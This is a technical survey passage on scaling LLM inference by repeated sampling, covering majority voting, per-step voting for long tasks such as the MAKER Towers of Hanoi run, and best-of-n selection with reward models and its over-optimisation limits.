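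Accuracy with one vote is a poor guide to how accuracy will change as votes are added. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which a single vote is right 75% of the time. With more votes, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls on another, climbs slowly on a third, dips and then recovers on a fourth, and rises and then declines on the fifth. It stays constant where the model always solves three quarters of the questions and never solves the rest, because every vote is then unanimous. For the same reason, voting can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that solves every yes-or-no question 85% of the time reaches 97% with five votes, while a model that always solves the same 90% of the questions and never solves the rest stays at 90%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind between real models.

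### More than two answers

Condorcet's threshold of 1/2 applies to two options. With more options, the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada's *Best-of-∞*, a 2026 conference paper discussed below, gives an example from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, solved one problem in only 17 of 85 attempts, yet the right answer was its most common one. On another problem it was right in 14 of 85 attempts, but a wrong answer was more common.

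*When More Sampling Hurts* examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but majority voting got 45% right. Therefore, on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the model was usually wrong, but its errors were scattered over several answers, so the correct answer was still the most common.

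The speed at which a vote settles depends on the margin, meaning the difference in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with N independent votes, m possible answers and a margin of γ, the vote returns the model's most frequent answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1) · exp(−Nγ²/2)

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed for a given guarantee. The bound is conservative. For 101 votes and a 60–40 split, it gives at least an 87% chance that the vote selects the more common answer, while the exact chance is 98%. The bound doesn't measure whether that answer is correct.

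### The plateau

In 2024, Brown and colleagues showed that voting can fall far behind coverage. They tested three ways of selecting an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at MATH problems: a majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. When the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

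A plain vote was bound to level off like this. The problems that the model first solves after hundreds of attempts are ones where the right answer turns up perhaps once in a thousand tries, and an answer that rare cannot become the most common one. (The reward model could in principle have picked out those rare answers, but in practice it did not.)

*When More Sampling Hurts*, published in June 2026, found a lower limit on the number of useful attempts. On its 500 problems, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Majority voting reached 45% accuracy by about 64 attempts and barely changed after that, while coverage at 256 attempts was 88%. The paper concludes that a vote normally settles within a few dozen attempts. It relates this number to the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each distinct answer. This is 2 for two equally likely answers and close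 to 1 when one answer dominates. The median on these problems was about 13, and the paper suggests using a small multiple of this figure as the number of attempts.

That rule of thumb is fair for a whole benchmark but unreliable for a single question. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49% of the time, the effective number of answers is 2, but it takes nearly 7,000 votes to identify the more common one with 95% probability. The benchmark curve flattens early because few questions are this close, and because on those that are, more votes may move the result towards the right answer or away from it.

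### Accuracy with unlimited votes

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated the accuracy that voting would reach with an unlimited number of votes. (Their "best-of" refers to majority voting, not to choosing by score.) They collected at least 80 answers per question from 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and took each model's most frequent answer as the limit. Three of the models scored as follows on AIME 2025, on the graduate-level multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and on 500 MATH problems:

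| Model | Questions | One answer | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA-Diamond | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2025 | 64.3% | 83.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | 65.8% | 72.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | MATH | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 72.0% | 73.2% |
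| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | MATH | 95.4% | 96.0% |

Voting helped in every row, and GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 votes. So the decline that Chen, Davis and colleagues found is not the usual outcome for these newer models. The kind of question probably matters too. Wrong votes on a four-choice question can fall on only three answers, whereas on a contest problem they can spread over hundreds of numbers. The AIME figures are rough because the contest has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

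Most of the gain from majority voting comes from the first few answers. When GPT-OSS-20B answered each AIME problem five times, a random pick from the five answers was right 76.3% of the time, and the majority vote was right on 85.4% of problems. At least one of the five answers was right on 91.0% of problems, so voting achieved about three fifths of the possible improvement over a random pick.

With majority voting, GPT-OSS-20B still got three of the 30 problems wrong. It had never solved one of them in 85 attempts, and had solved a second one three times. Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer to one problem was 60,671, which a simple range check would have ruled out because the contest's answers are all below 1,000. The correct answer had 28% of the votes.

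### When to stop voting

A fixed number of votes wastes computing on questions where the model always gives the same answer. Komiyama and colleagues propose an adaptive rule:

1. Generate an answer and add it to the count.
2. Estimate the probability P that the leading answer is really the model's most frequent one. The estimate comes from simulating answer distributions that fit the counts so far, with a little weight reserved for answers that have not yet appeared.
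3. Compute s · P / (1 − P), where s is the number of different answers so far. Stop if the result reaches a chosen threshold, or if the number of answers reaches a maximum, such as 100. Otherwise return to step 1.

For GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH problems, this rule matched the accuracy of a fixed ten answers per question with an average of three, and that of a fixed 100 with an average of about ten. The saving in tokens was smaller because the rule stops earliest on easy questions, where each answer is short. Another method in the survey, difficulty-adaptive self-consistency, sets the number of attempts based on the question's predicted difficulty.

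An adaptive rule stops sampling when the leading answer is unlikely to change. This saves computing but does not raise the accuracy that majority voting can reach. The rule stops just as quickly whether the model keeps repeating a wrong answer or the right one.

### Proofs, programs and reports

Proofs, long programs and research reports can be right in many different forms, so each attempt usually differs from the others and gets only one vote. Several methods get around this, but they all replace the simple count with something less dependable.

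*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) compares outputs by the numerical representations that a model computes for them, and favours those most similar to the rest. On short programs and mathematics problems, the method's results improved as the number of attempts grew, then levelled off. The gains were smaller on news summaries. The approach looks weak for long proofs, because a proof with one false step can be almost identical to a correct one. For programs, a better test of agreement is to run them on the same inputs and group them by their outputs, as AlphaCode did.

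A system can also vote on verdicts, by having a model judge the same proof many times and rejecting the proof if enough of the judgments are negative. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this with up to 64 judgments per proof. With one of its judge models, and a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct proofs, increasing the number of judgments from 16 to 64 did not catch more wrong proofs. The share caught went from 41.4% to 39.7% on one problem set and stayed at 35.6% on another. Repeating the judgment averages out the judge's random errors but not the errors it makes every time.

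A long task can also be divided into steps with short outputs, with a separate vote on each step. This works only if a program can identify which of a step's outputs match.

### What the size of the majority tells

A vote of 5–0 seems more trustworthy than a vote of 3–2, and on most sets of questions it is. How much more depends on the questions. In the earlier example, where half the questions have a solve rate of 0.8 and half a solve rate of 0.4, five votes on two possible answers give:

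| Result of the vote | Share of questions | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 21% | 81% |
| 4–1 | 38% | 65% |
| 3–2 | 42% | 52% |

Even a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in five here. If the hard questions had a solve rate of 0.2 instead of 0.4, unanimous answers would be right only half the time. The model would give wrong answers as consistently as right ones, so no number of votes could distinguish the two kinds of question.

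With solve rates of 0.8 and 0.4, by contrast, extra votes do provide information that the majority rule ignores. After 1,000 votes, nearly every question has either a correct majority of about 80% or a wrong majority of about 60%. The accuracy of the vote has fallen to 50%, but a user who knew this pattern from questions with known answers could tell which results to trust. The pattern is less clear on real questions. GPT-OSS-20B's 20% plurality on the AIME problem was right, and GPT-3.5's 56% majority on the AVERITEC claim was wrong.

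The size of a majority is therefore a usable measure of confidence only after someone has checked it against an answer key on similar questions. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presents each multiple-choice question in eight different ways and reports both the accuracy of unanimous answers and the share of questions with unanimous answers. Both figures are necessary because requiring more agreement can raise accuracy simply by leaving more questions unanswered. In the example above, a user who accepted only 5–0 results would still have to settle 79% of the questions another way.

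## Voting on every step of a long task

Voting on each step of a long task, instead of on the finished results, can correct a mistake before it affects later steps.

### Why long tasks need very low error rates

If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, its first mistake comes on average at the 100th step. It completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

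H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps, it would need an error rate of about one in 20 million steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption is quite true. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, although models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Models also repair some mistakes, though not often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps on tasks that required many tool calls.

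The formula is still a good rough guide. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) measured how far ten models got through arithmetic procedures before their first mistake. On average, they got through 88.8% of a 5-step procedure and 28.4% of a 95-step one. A constant error rate of 4% per step would give 89% and 25%.

### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept that the model will keep making mistakes and try to correct each one where it occurs. Their system, MAKER, repeats four operations:

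1. Give the model the instructions and the current state of the task, and ask for a single step: one action and the state that results from it.
2. Discard the reply if it is too long or badly formatted, and ask again. (The paper calls this red-flagging.)
3. Count each remaining reply as a vote, and keep asking until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. Pass the winning state to a fresh call, which sees nothing of the earlier work.

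The chance that a step comes out right follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with the rival k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second. The ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning. Therefore

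P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and for a task of s steps

P(no error in the whole task) = P(step right)^s

The average number of votes per step is close to k/(2p − 1) when the step is nearly certain to come out right. For a task of 1,048,575 steps, the formulas give:

| p | Lead k | Wrong steps after voting | No error in the whole task | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost never | 2.0 |
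| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 80% | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% | 10.0 |

At p = 0.9, a 95% chance of a perfect run therefore needs a lead of 8 votes. That takes only about ten calls per step. Without voting, the model would fail after about ten steps.

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. Raising k by one multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p = 0.99. One more vote of lead is then enough for a task 99 times as long. In general, for a target probability t of a perfect run, k must be at least about

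ln(s / −ln t) / ln(p/(1 − p))

so it grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls grows in proportion to s · ln s.

Cost behaves quite differently if each call handles a block of m steps. A reply is then right only if all m steps are, which happens with probability p^m, and most of the wrong replies go wrong in different places and match nothing. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the expected cost is roughly proportional to

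s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1))

The factor p^(m−1) in the denominator makes cost rise exponentially with m. With p = 0.99 and a 95% target, blocks of 1,000 steps cost about 17,000 times as much as single steps, even though the required lead falls from 4 to 3. But blocks of ten steps cost only 9% more than single steps, and the formula omits the cost of resending the instructions with every call. The formula therefore rules out long blocks but doesn't show that single steps are best.

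### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Every prompt contained a known strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Each reply had to give the next move and the new position of every disk. Two replies counted as votes for the same answer only if both parts matched exactly.

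The team first tested several models on a sample of steps to find the cheapest one for the full task. Among the commercial models, this was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning. Its error rate was low enough for a lead of 3, which by the formula above gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36% of steps. The full run made no errors. A simpler rule, stopping as soon as any answer had three votes, would have produced the same solution.

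The calculation assumes that errors at a given step are independent. In two runs of gpt-4.1-mini over the same 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. This rules out widespread repetition of errors, but the sample covers less than 1% of the task, and in the full run some steps were much harder than the rest. The worst was step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the wrong replies mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Luckily, they disagreed about where disk 13 should now appear in the list, so the votes for this wrong move were split between two candidates. Meyerson and colleagues drew more votes after the decision, and the right answer's lead kept growing.

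Discarding suspect replies helped mainly on steps where the model erred repeatedly. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole task. With a generous length limit and a program that repaired bad formatting, this happened on many more steps. With a 750-token limit and a strict format check, it happened on fewer.

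The format check also served partly as a verifier, because it rejected any reply whose new position did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, even if the reply was otherwise well formatted.

### Steps that are usually wrong

The formulas use a single p for every step, but one bad step can undo the result. Suppose a model always gets a million steps right but gets one other step right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to that step are all the same. Without voting, the task succeeds 40% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by 3 votes lowers this to 23%, and requiring a lead of 8 lowers it to 4%. As in Condorcet's theorem, voting lowers accuracy when each vote is right less than half the time.

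Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in a puzzle with fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides on a one-dimensional board in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They supplied the strategy, as in the Hanoi experiment, and gave OpenAI's o4-mini one move per call:

| Pieces per side | Moves | Single replies | Voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
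| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

On most steps o4-mini was almost never wrong, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and tended to repeat the same mistake, so more votes would not have helped. By contrast, on the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate did not exceed 8% on any step.

Their method, LEAD, gives up some of the isolation between steps. It first collects several single-step votes and accepts the answer if all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and LEAD takes a vote among the answers these longer predictions give for the current step. A model that gets a hard step wrong when it starts there may get it right if it starts one step earlier. With o4-mini, LEAD used roughly four to five times as many tokens as plain step voting and solved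 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces per side.

The experiment seriously challenges MAKER's generality, but it does not quite test MAKER itself, because the voting method in the comparison did not discard suspect replies. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding would catch systematic errors. But in the hardest steps they print, the usual mistake was to drop or add a piece in a long row of identical ones, which left the board too short or too long. A check like MAKER's, that every piece is still there, would have discarded those replies. It would not catch wrong answers that are well-formed, such as the one at step 10,241.

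The hard steps differed a good deal between models, which suggests that mixing models could help. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) divides a task into small actions and has several models vote on each. It calculates that five votes cut a 5% error rate to 0.11% if errors are independent. It also reports a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability, but this equals the ratio between 5% and its theoretical target of 3.4 errors per million, so it looks more like a restatement of the calculation than a separate measurement.

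### What the method needs from a task

Humans supplied the strategy for the Hanoi puzzle and defined the steps, each of which had exactly one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to test whether models can follow instructions over very many steps. They distinguish *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (finding one), and leave insight to future work. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise describes MAKER as executing "a known plan".

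The researchers made a first attempt at letting the system divide the task itself. On multiplication, some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, and others voted on the proposals and on the combined answers. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but the way to divide a multiplication into parts is taught in school, and nobody has a comparable method for an open research problem.

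The Hanoi puzzle is also easy to hand over, because three short lists contain everything the next call needs. Most work is harder to hand over. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) warns that each hand-over passes on only a summary, from which the next agent has to reconstruct the rest. It cites an earlier experiment on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark, in which dividing a strictly sequential task among several agents cut performance by 39% to 70%.

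*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of value-added tax decisions, compared one agent doing everything with four increasingly fine divisions of the work, without step voting. The single agent made 49 wrong decisions, the two best intermediate divisions made 34 each, and the finest made 46. With the finest division, 39 of the failures began at the last step, where one agent had to reconcile all the earlier records. The differences are modest for a pilot of this size, but they fit the finding from Checkers Jumping that the smallest step is not always the best.

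The parts of a proof or program can also depend on each other in more complicated ways than a chain. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models such a task as a set of yes-or-no subclaims, such as "this proof step is valid", with checks that each cover several subclaims. A passing check certifies all of its subclaims at once, but a failing check identifies the faulty one only if the others are already known to be right. The theory, which borrows its mathematics from error-correcting codes, predicts how many subclaims stay unresolved when agents abstain, checks time out or messages get lost. It assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct. As the paper states, it does not cover confident mistakes or failures that agents share. These errors also defeat step voting.

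Some parts of research come close to meeting the conditions. Pushkin and Abbé say the plan is often trivial or already given in long tasks such as restructuring programs and translating proofs into formal language. Step voting suits steps with a single short answer, such as copying a value from a table, converting a unit, or deciding whether a study meets a fixed criterion. It is less useful for formal proofs, because a proof checker can test each step directly. Choosing a question, finding the key idea of a proof, and interpreting a surprising result have neither a supplied plan nor a single right answer to vote on.

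Even on suitable work, someone has to estimate p before choosing k. That was easy for the puzzle, because the right answer to every step is known. Elsewhere, people have to check a sample of steps, and a modest sample will probably miss a hard step that occurs once in 100,000. A close vote can alert a reviewer to some of these steps, but not to those where the model always makes the same mistake. When Pushkin and Abbé tried GPT-5.2 on Checkers Jumping with 17 pieces per side, all 17 votes agreed on a wrong answer often enough that they expected the model to solve almost no puzzles, so they raised the number of votes to 70.

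## Best-of-n: choosing the answer with the highest score

Best-of-n submits the attempt with the highest score, so it can select a right answer that appears only once among many attempts, which a majority vote cannot do. But a rare wrong answer can also get the highest score, and this becomes more likely as the number of attempts grows.

### Where the scores come from

The verifier in best-of-n is often a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number. Developers can train the reward model on right and wrong solutions if an answer key exists. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong based on its final answer, and trained their verifier to predict the label. Solutions that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as right, so some labels were misleading.

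Without an answer key, people or a larger model can say which of two responses is better. Training then adjusts the scores r to fit these preferences, usually with the formula

P(i is preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

so that a lead of two points means an 88% chance of being preferred. A general-purpose model can also act as the scorer if a prompt asks it for a mark out of ten.

A verifier can be useful without checking the work closely. Cobbe and colleagues got better results with a large generator and a small verifier than with a small generator and a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of quality. A verifier that relies on such signs can score most attempts correctly but still get a few badly wrong.

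### Why only the top scores matter in the end

Suppose the verifier has a fixed set of possible scores. Let R_b be the chance that an attempt scores b or lower, and q_b the share of attempts with score b that are right. All n attempts score b or lower with probability R_b^n. The highest score is therefore exactly b with probability R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n, where b−1 means the next score down. Best-of-n then submits a random attempt from those with score b, so

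P(submitted attempt is right) = Σ (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) · q_b, summed over all scores b

Iyengar proves this formula and its consequence for large n. For every score below the top one, R_b is less than 1, so R_b^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Only the top score's term remains, and the chance of success approaches the share of right answers among the attempts with the top score. In the limit, the verifier's quality on all other attempts has no effect on the chance of success.

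For example, suppose a generator solves a problem 30% of the time, and a verifier scores 1,000 typical attempts like this:

| Score | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 8 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| 3 | 59 | 631 | 9% |

This is a good verifier on average. A randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time, ties with it 25% of the time, and scores lower only 3% of the time. The formula gives these results, next to those of a second verifier that is identical except that it gives the ten top-scoring attempts a 3:

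| Attempts | Coverage | Best-of-n | Best-of-n, second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 65% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | 72% | 78% |
| 30 | 100% | 62% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 36% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 80% |

With the first verifier, accuracy peaks at ten attempts and then falls well below that of a single attempt. It falls because nine in every thousand attempts are wrong but score 10. The chance that any attempt scores 10 is only 10% with ten attempts, but 63% with 100.

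### Average scores and extreme scores

Real reward models give scores on a continuous scale. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right attempt and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly

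μ + σ · √(2 ln m)

With few attempts the means matter most, and right answers usually have the higher mean. As m grows, the second term takes over, and the group with the larger spread wins. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of attempts at which the wrong answers catch up:

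n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. If the means are 1 point apart, n* is about 7. A gap of 1.5 points gives 90, and a gap of 2 points gives about 3,000. The safe number of attempts is thus very sensitive to small differences between verifiers, or between problems. (The reverse can also happen. If right answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, accuracy falls before it rises.)

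Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score attempts recorded by Brown and colleagues, who had made 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. On many problems, best-of-n improved slowly, levelled off or got worse while coverage kept rising.

### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when selecting harder for a score makes the true quality worse. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions was an early case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences,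 then used the small models to select responses and checked the gold scores of the selected responses.

The average gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d · (α − β·d), with d = √(ln n − (n−1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the submitted responses from the generator's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with data up to n = 60,000.

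The decline is gradual because d grows slowly, from 2.4 at 1,000 attempts to 3.2 at 60,000. If the peak were at 1,000 attempts, the gold score at 60,000 would still be 91% of its maximum. However, an average quality score can hide worse results on individual problems, and a nearly correct proof or program may be useless.

Random noise in the scores would not explain a decline in quality. If a reward model's score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, an answer with a higher score still has higher expected quality, though the difference in expected quality is smaller than the difference in score. More attempts would therefore keep helping. Gao and colleagues concluded from the decline that there was another cause, such as errors that are larger among unusually high scores.

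More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain from selection is at most proportional to

√(min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K = d² is the amount of selection, M is the number of comparisons used in training, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-n, K is roughly ln n, so the bound stops rising once n reaches a level proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. If all comparisons are relevant, going from a thousand to a million of them raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation.

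### How many attempts to use

Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out when best-of-n is the best possible rule, and *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports and extends their result. Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing the right answer, so that finding it takes somewhat more than 1/p attempts. Suppose also that the reward model's mean squared error over the generator's output is ε². A wrong answer with probability 1/n turns up about once in n attempts. Its squared error has a weight of only 1/n in the mean, so the reward model could overrate it by as much as √(n·ε²) without pushing the mean squared error above ε². In the worst case, best-of-n therefore falls short of a perfect selector by an amount that grows like √(n·ε²).

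If p = 5% and ε² = 0.001, the worst-case shortfall, ignoring constant factors, is 0.14 at 20 attempts, 0.32 at 100, and 1 at 1,000, where nothing is guaranteed. No rule can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than √(ε²/p), which is also 0.14. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal when n is near 1/p, but may be far from optimal when n is much larger. Choosing n is difficult because p differs from problem to problem and the user does not know it.

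One remedy is to cap n. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores of the attempts so far and assume that the curve with the higher mean represents the right answers. After at least 32 attempts, they stop sampling if the curve with the lower mean has the larger spread and the number of attempts has passed the estimated n*. On problems where further attempts lowered accuracy, this rule beat plain best-of-n with fewer attempts. It needs no answer key, but its assumption that right answers score higher on average may be false on the problems where the verifier is worst.

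Another remedy lowers the scores of unusual attempts, because reward models are most accurate on typical output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to the estimated uncertainty of the reward model's score. In the example above, this would help only if the nine wrong attempts with a score of 10 looked unusual.

A third approach combines scores with votes. Cobbe and colleagues let only the top-scoring solutions vote. The best number of voters was three to five out of 100 solutions, and about 30 out of 3,200. Di and colleagues reverse the order: they discard every answer whose share of the attempts is below a threshold, then choose the one with the highest average score. With 500 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, a small Qwen model's results were:

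| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 83.6% |
| Majority vote | 86.4% |
| Score among frequent answers, five thresholds | 86.0–87.4% |

The best threshold gained only five problems over a plain vote, and the lowest did slightly worse. But on contest problems from 2024, the combination held steady between 200 and 2,000 attempts and beat both other rules, while best-of-n tended to decline.

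### Best-of-n and accept-or-reject sampling

The same scores can also drive accept-or-reject sampling, which submits the first attempt to reach a pass mark. Each pass mark gives the verifier a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every pass mark gives the *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic). It starts near the bottom left, where a strict pass mark rejects almost everything, and ends at the top right, where the verifier accepts everything. For the first verifier in the example, with no limit on the number of attempts:

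| Pass mark | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Precision | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 10% | 100 |
| 8 | 9.9% | 80.3% | 78% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1 |

Accept-or-reject sampling with a pass mark of 8 gives 78% accuracy with about three attempts, whereas best-of-n never gets above 72%. The pass mark does better here because it treats scores of 8 and 10 alike. Best-of-n would have the same 78% limit if the user merged the two scores. However, a user who tried to be careful by setting the pass mark at 10 would need 100 attempts per answer and be wrong 90% of the time.

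*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves general results comparing the two methods. The main results apply to a single problem with a *concave* ROC curve, one whose slope never increases from left to right. With such a curve, attempts with higher scores are always at least as likely to be right. The example's curve is not concave, because its slope rises from 0.26 to 9.3 and then falls to 0.22.

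If the curve is concave, best-of-n never becomes less accurate with more attempts, so a fall in accuracy on a single problem as n grows is a sign that some answers with higher scores are less likely to be correct than answers with lower ones. Accept-or-reject sampling is also at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of attempts, because it stops once an attempt reaches the pass mark, while best-of-n always makes n attempts. In practice, though, the number of attempts each task needs is unpredictable, attempts are harder to run in parallel, and someone has to choose the pass mark.

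The advantage disappears as computing grows. If s is the slope of the ROC curve at its left end and π is the generator's solve rate, both methods approach the same accuracy:

s·π / (s·π + 1 − π)

For the example, s = 0.26 and π = 0.3 give 10%, as before. If some right attempts score higher than every wrong one, both methods approach 100%. Dorner and colleagues found the predicted pattern on school mathematics and MATH problems, with Qwen models as generator and verifiers. Accept-or-reject sampling did better with few attempts, and best-of-n caught up as the number of attempts grew.

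### Why small trials mislead

The gain from a second attempt depends instead on the area under the ROC curve, A, which is the chance that a right attempt outscores a wrong one, counting ties as half. The gain equals π(1 − π)(2A − 1). In the example, A is 0.85, so a second attempt raises accuracy from 30% to 45%. The final accuracy depends only on the slope at the left end of the curve, and two curves can have nearly the same area but very different slopes there.

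Dorner and colleagues prove that this makes extrapolation impossible without further assumptions. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of attempts already measured, there are two other verifiers that match the measured accuracies as closely as one likes. With more attempts, the accuracy of one eventually reaches 100%, while that of the other falls to zero. Assuming that the accuracy curve is concave rules out the fall but doesn't determine how high accuracy will rise. In one of their experiments, several verifiers gave almost identical results on a school mathematics question up to three attempts and then diverged.

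Modest extrapolation can still work, because the theorem describes only what could happen. Iyengar used two to six attempts per issue to forecast a coding agent's best-of-n results on SWE-bench Verified at up to 16 attempts. A simple fitted curve was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, and a forecast from the formula for top scores was off by 3.3. But results from 16 attempts provide little evidence about outcomes that occur once in a thousand attempts.

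Predicting which models will gain most at a fixed n may be easier. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2027) ranked models by their predicted gain from best-of-64, using four statistics of sampled answers, such as how agreement among the answers varied between questions. The rank correlation with the measured gains was 0.90. For an earlier version with 18 statistics, the correlation turned negative when Zhang and Li left all programming tasks out of the training data, so the method needs examples from the domain where it will be used.

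### The same score on two benchmarks

Iyengar gives an example of how much the result depends on the task. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the attempts, and Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers into one score, ranked them. The alternative was to ask judge models whether each attempt was right and submit a random one of those they accepted.

| Questions | Highest combined score | Judges |
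|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86–93% | about 81% |
| GPQA | about 43% | 46–49%, with one judge call per attempt |

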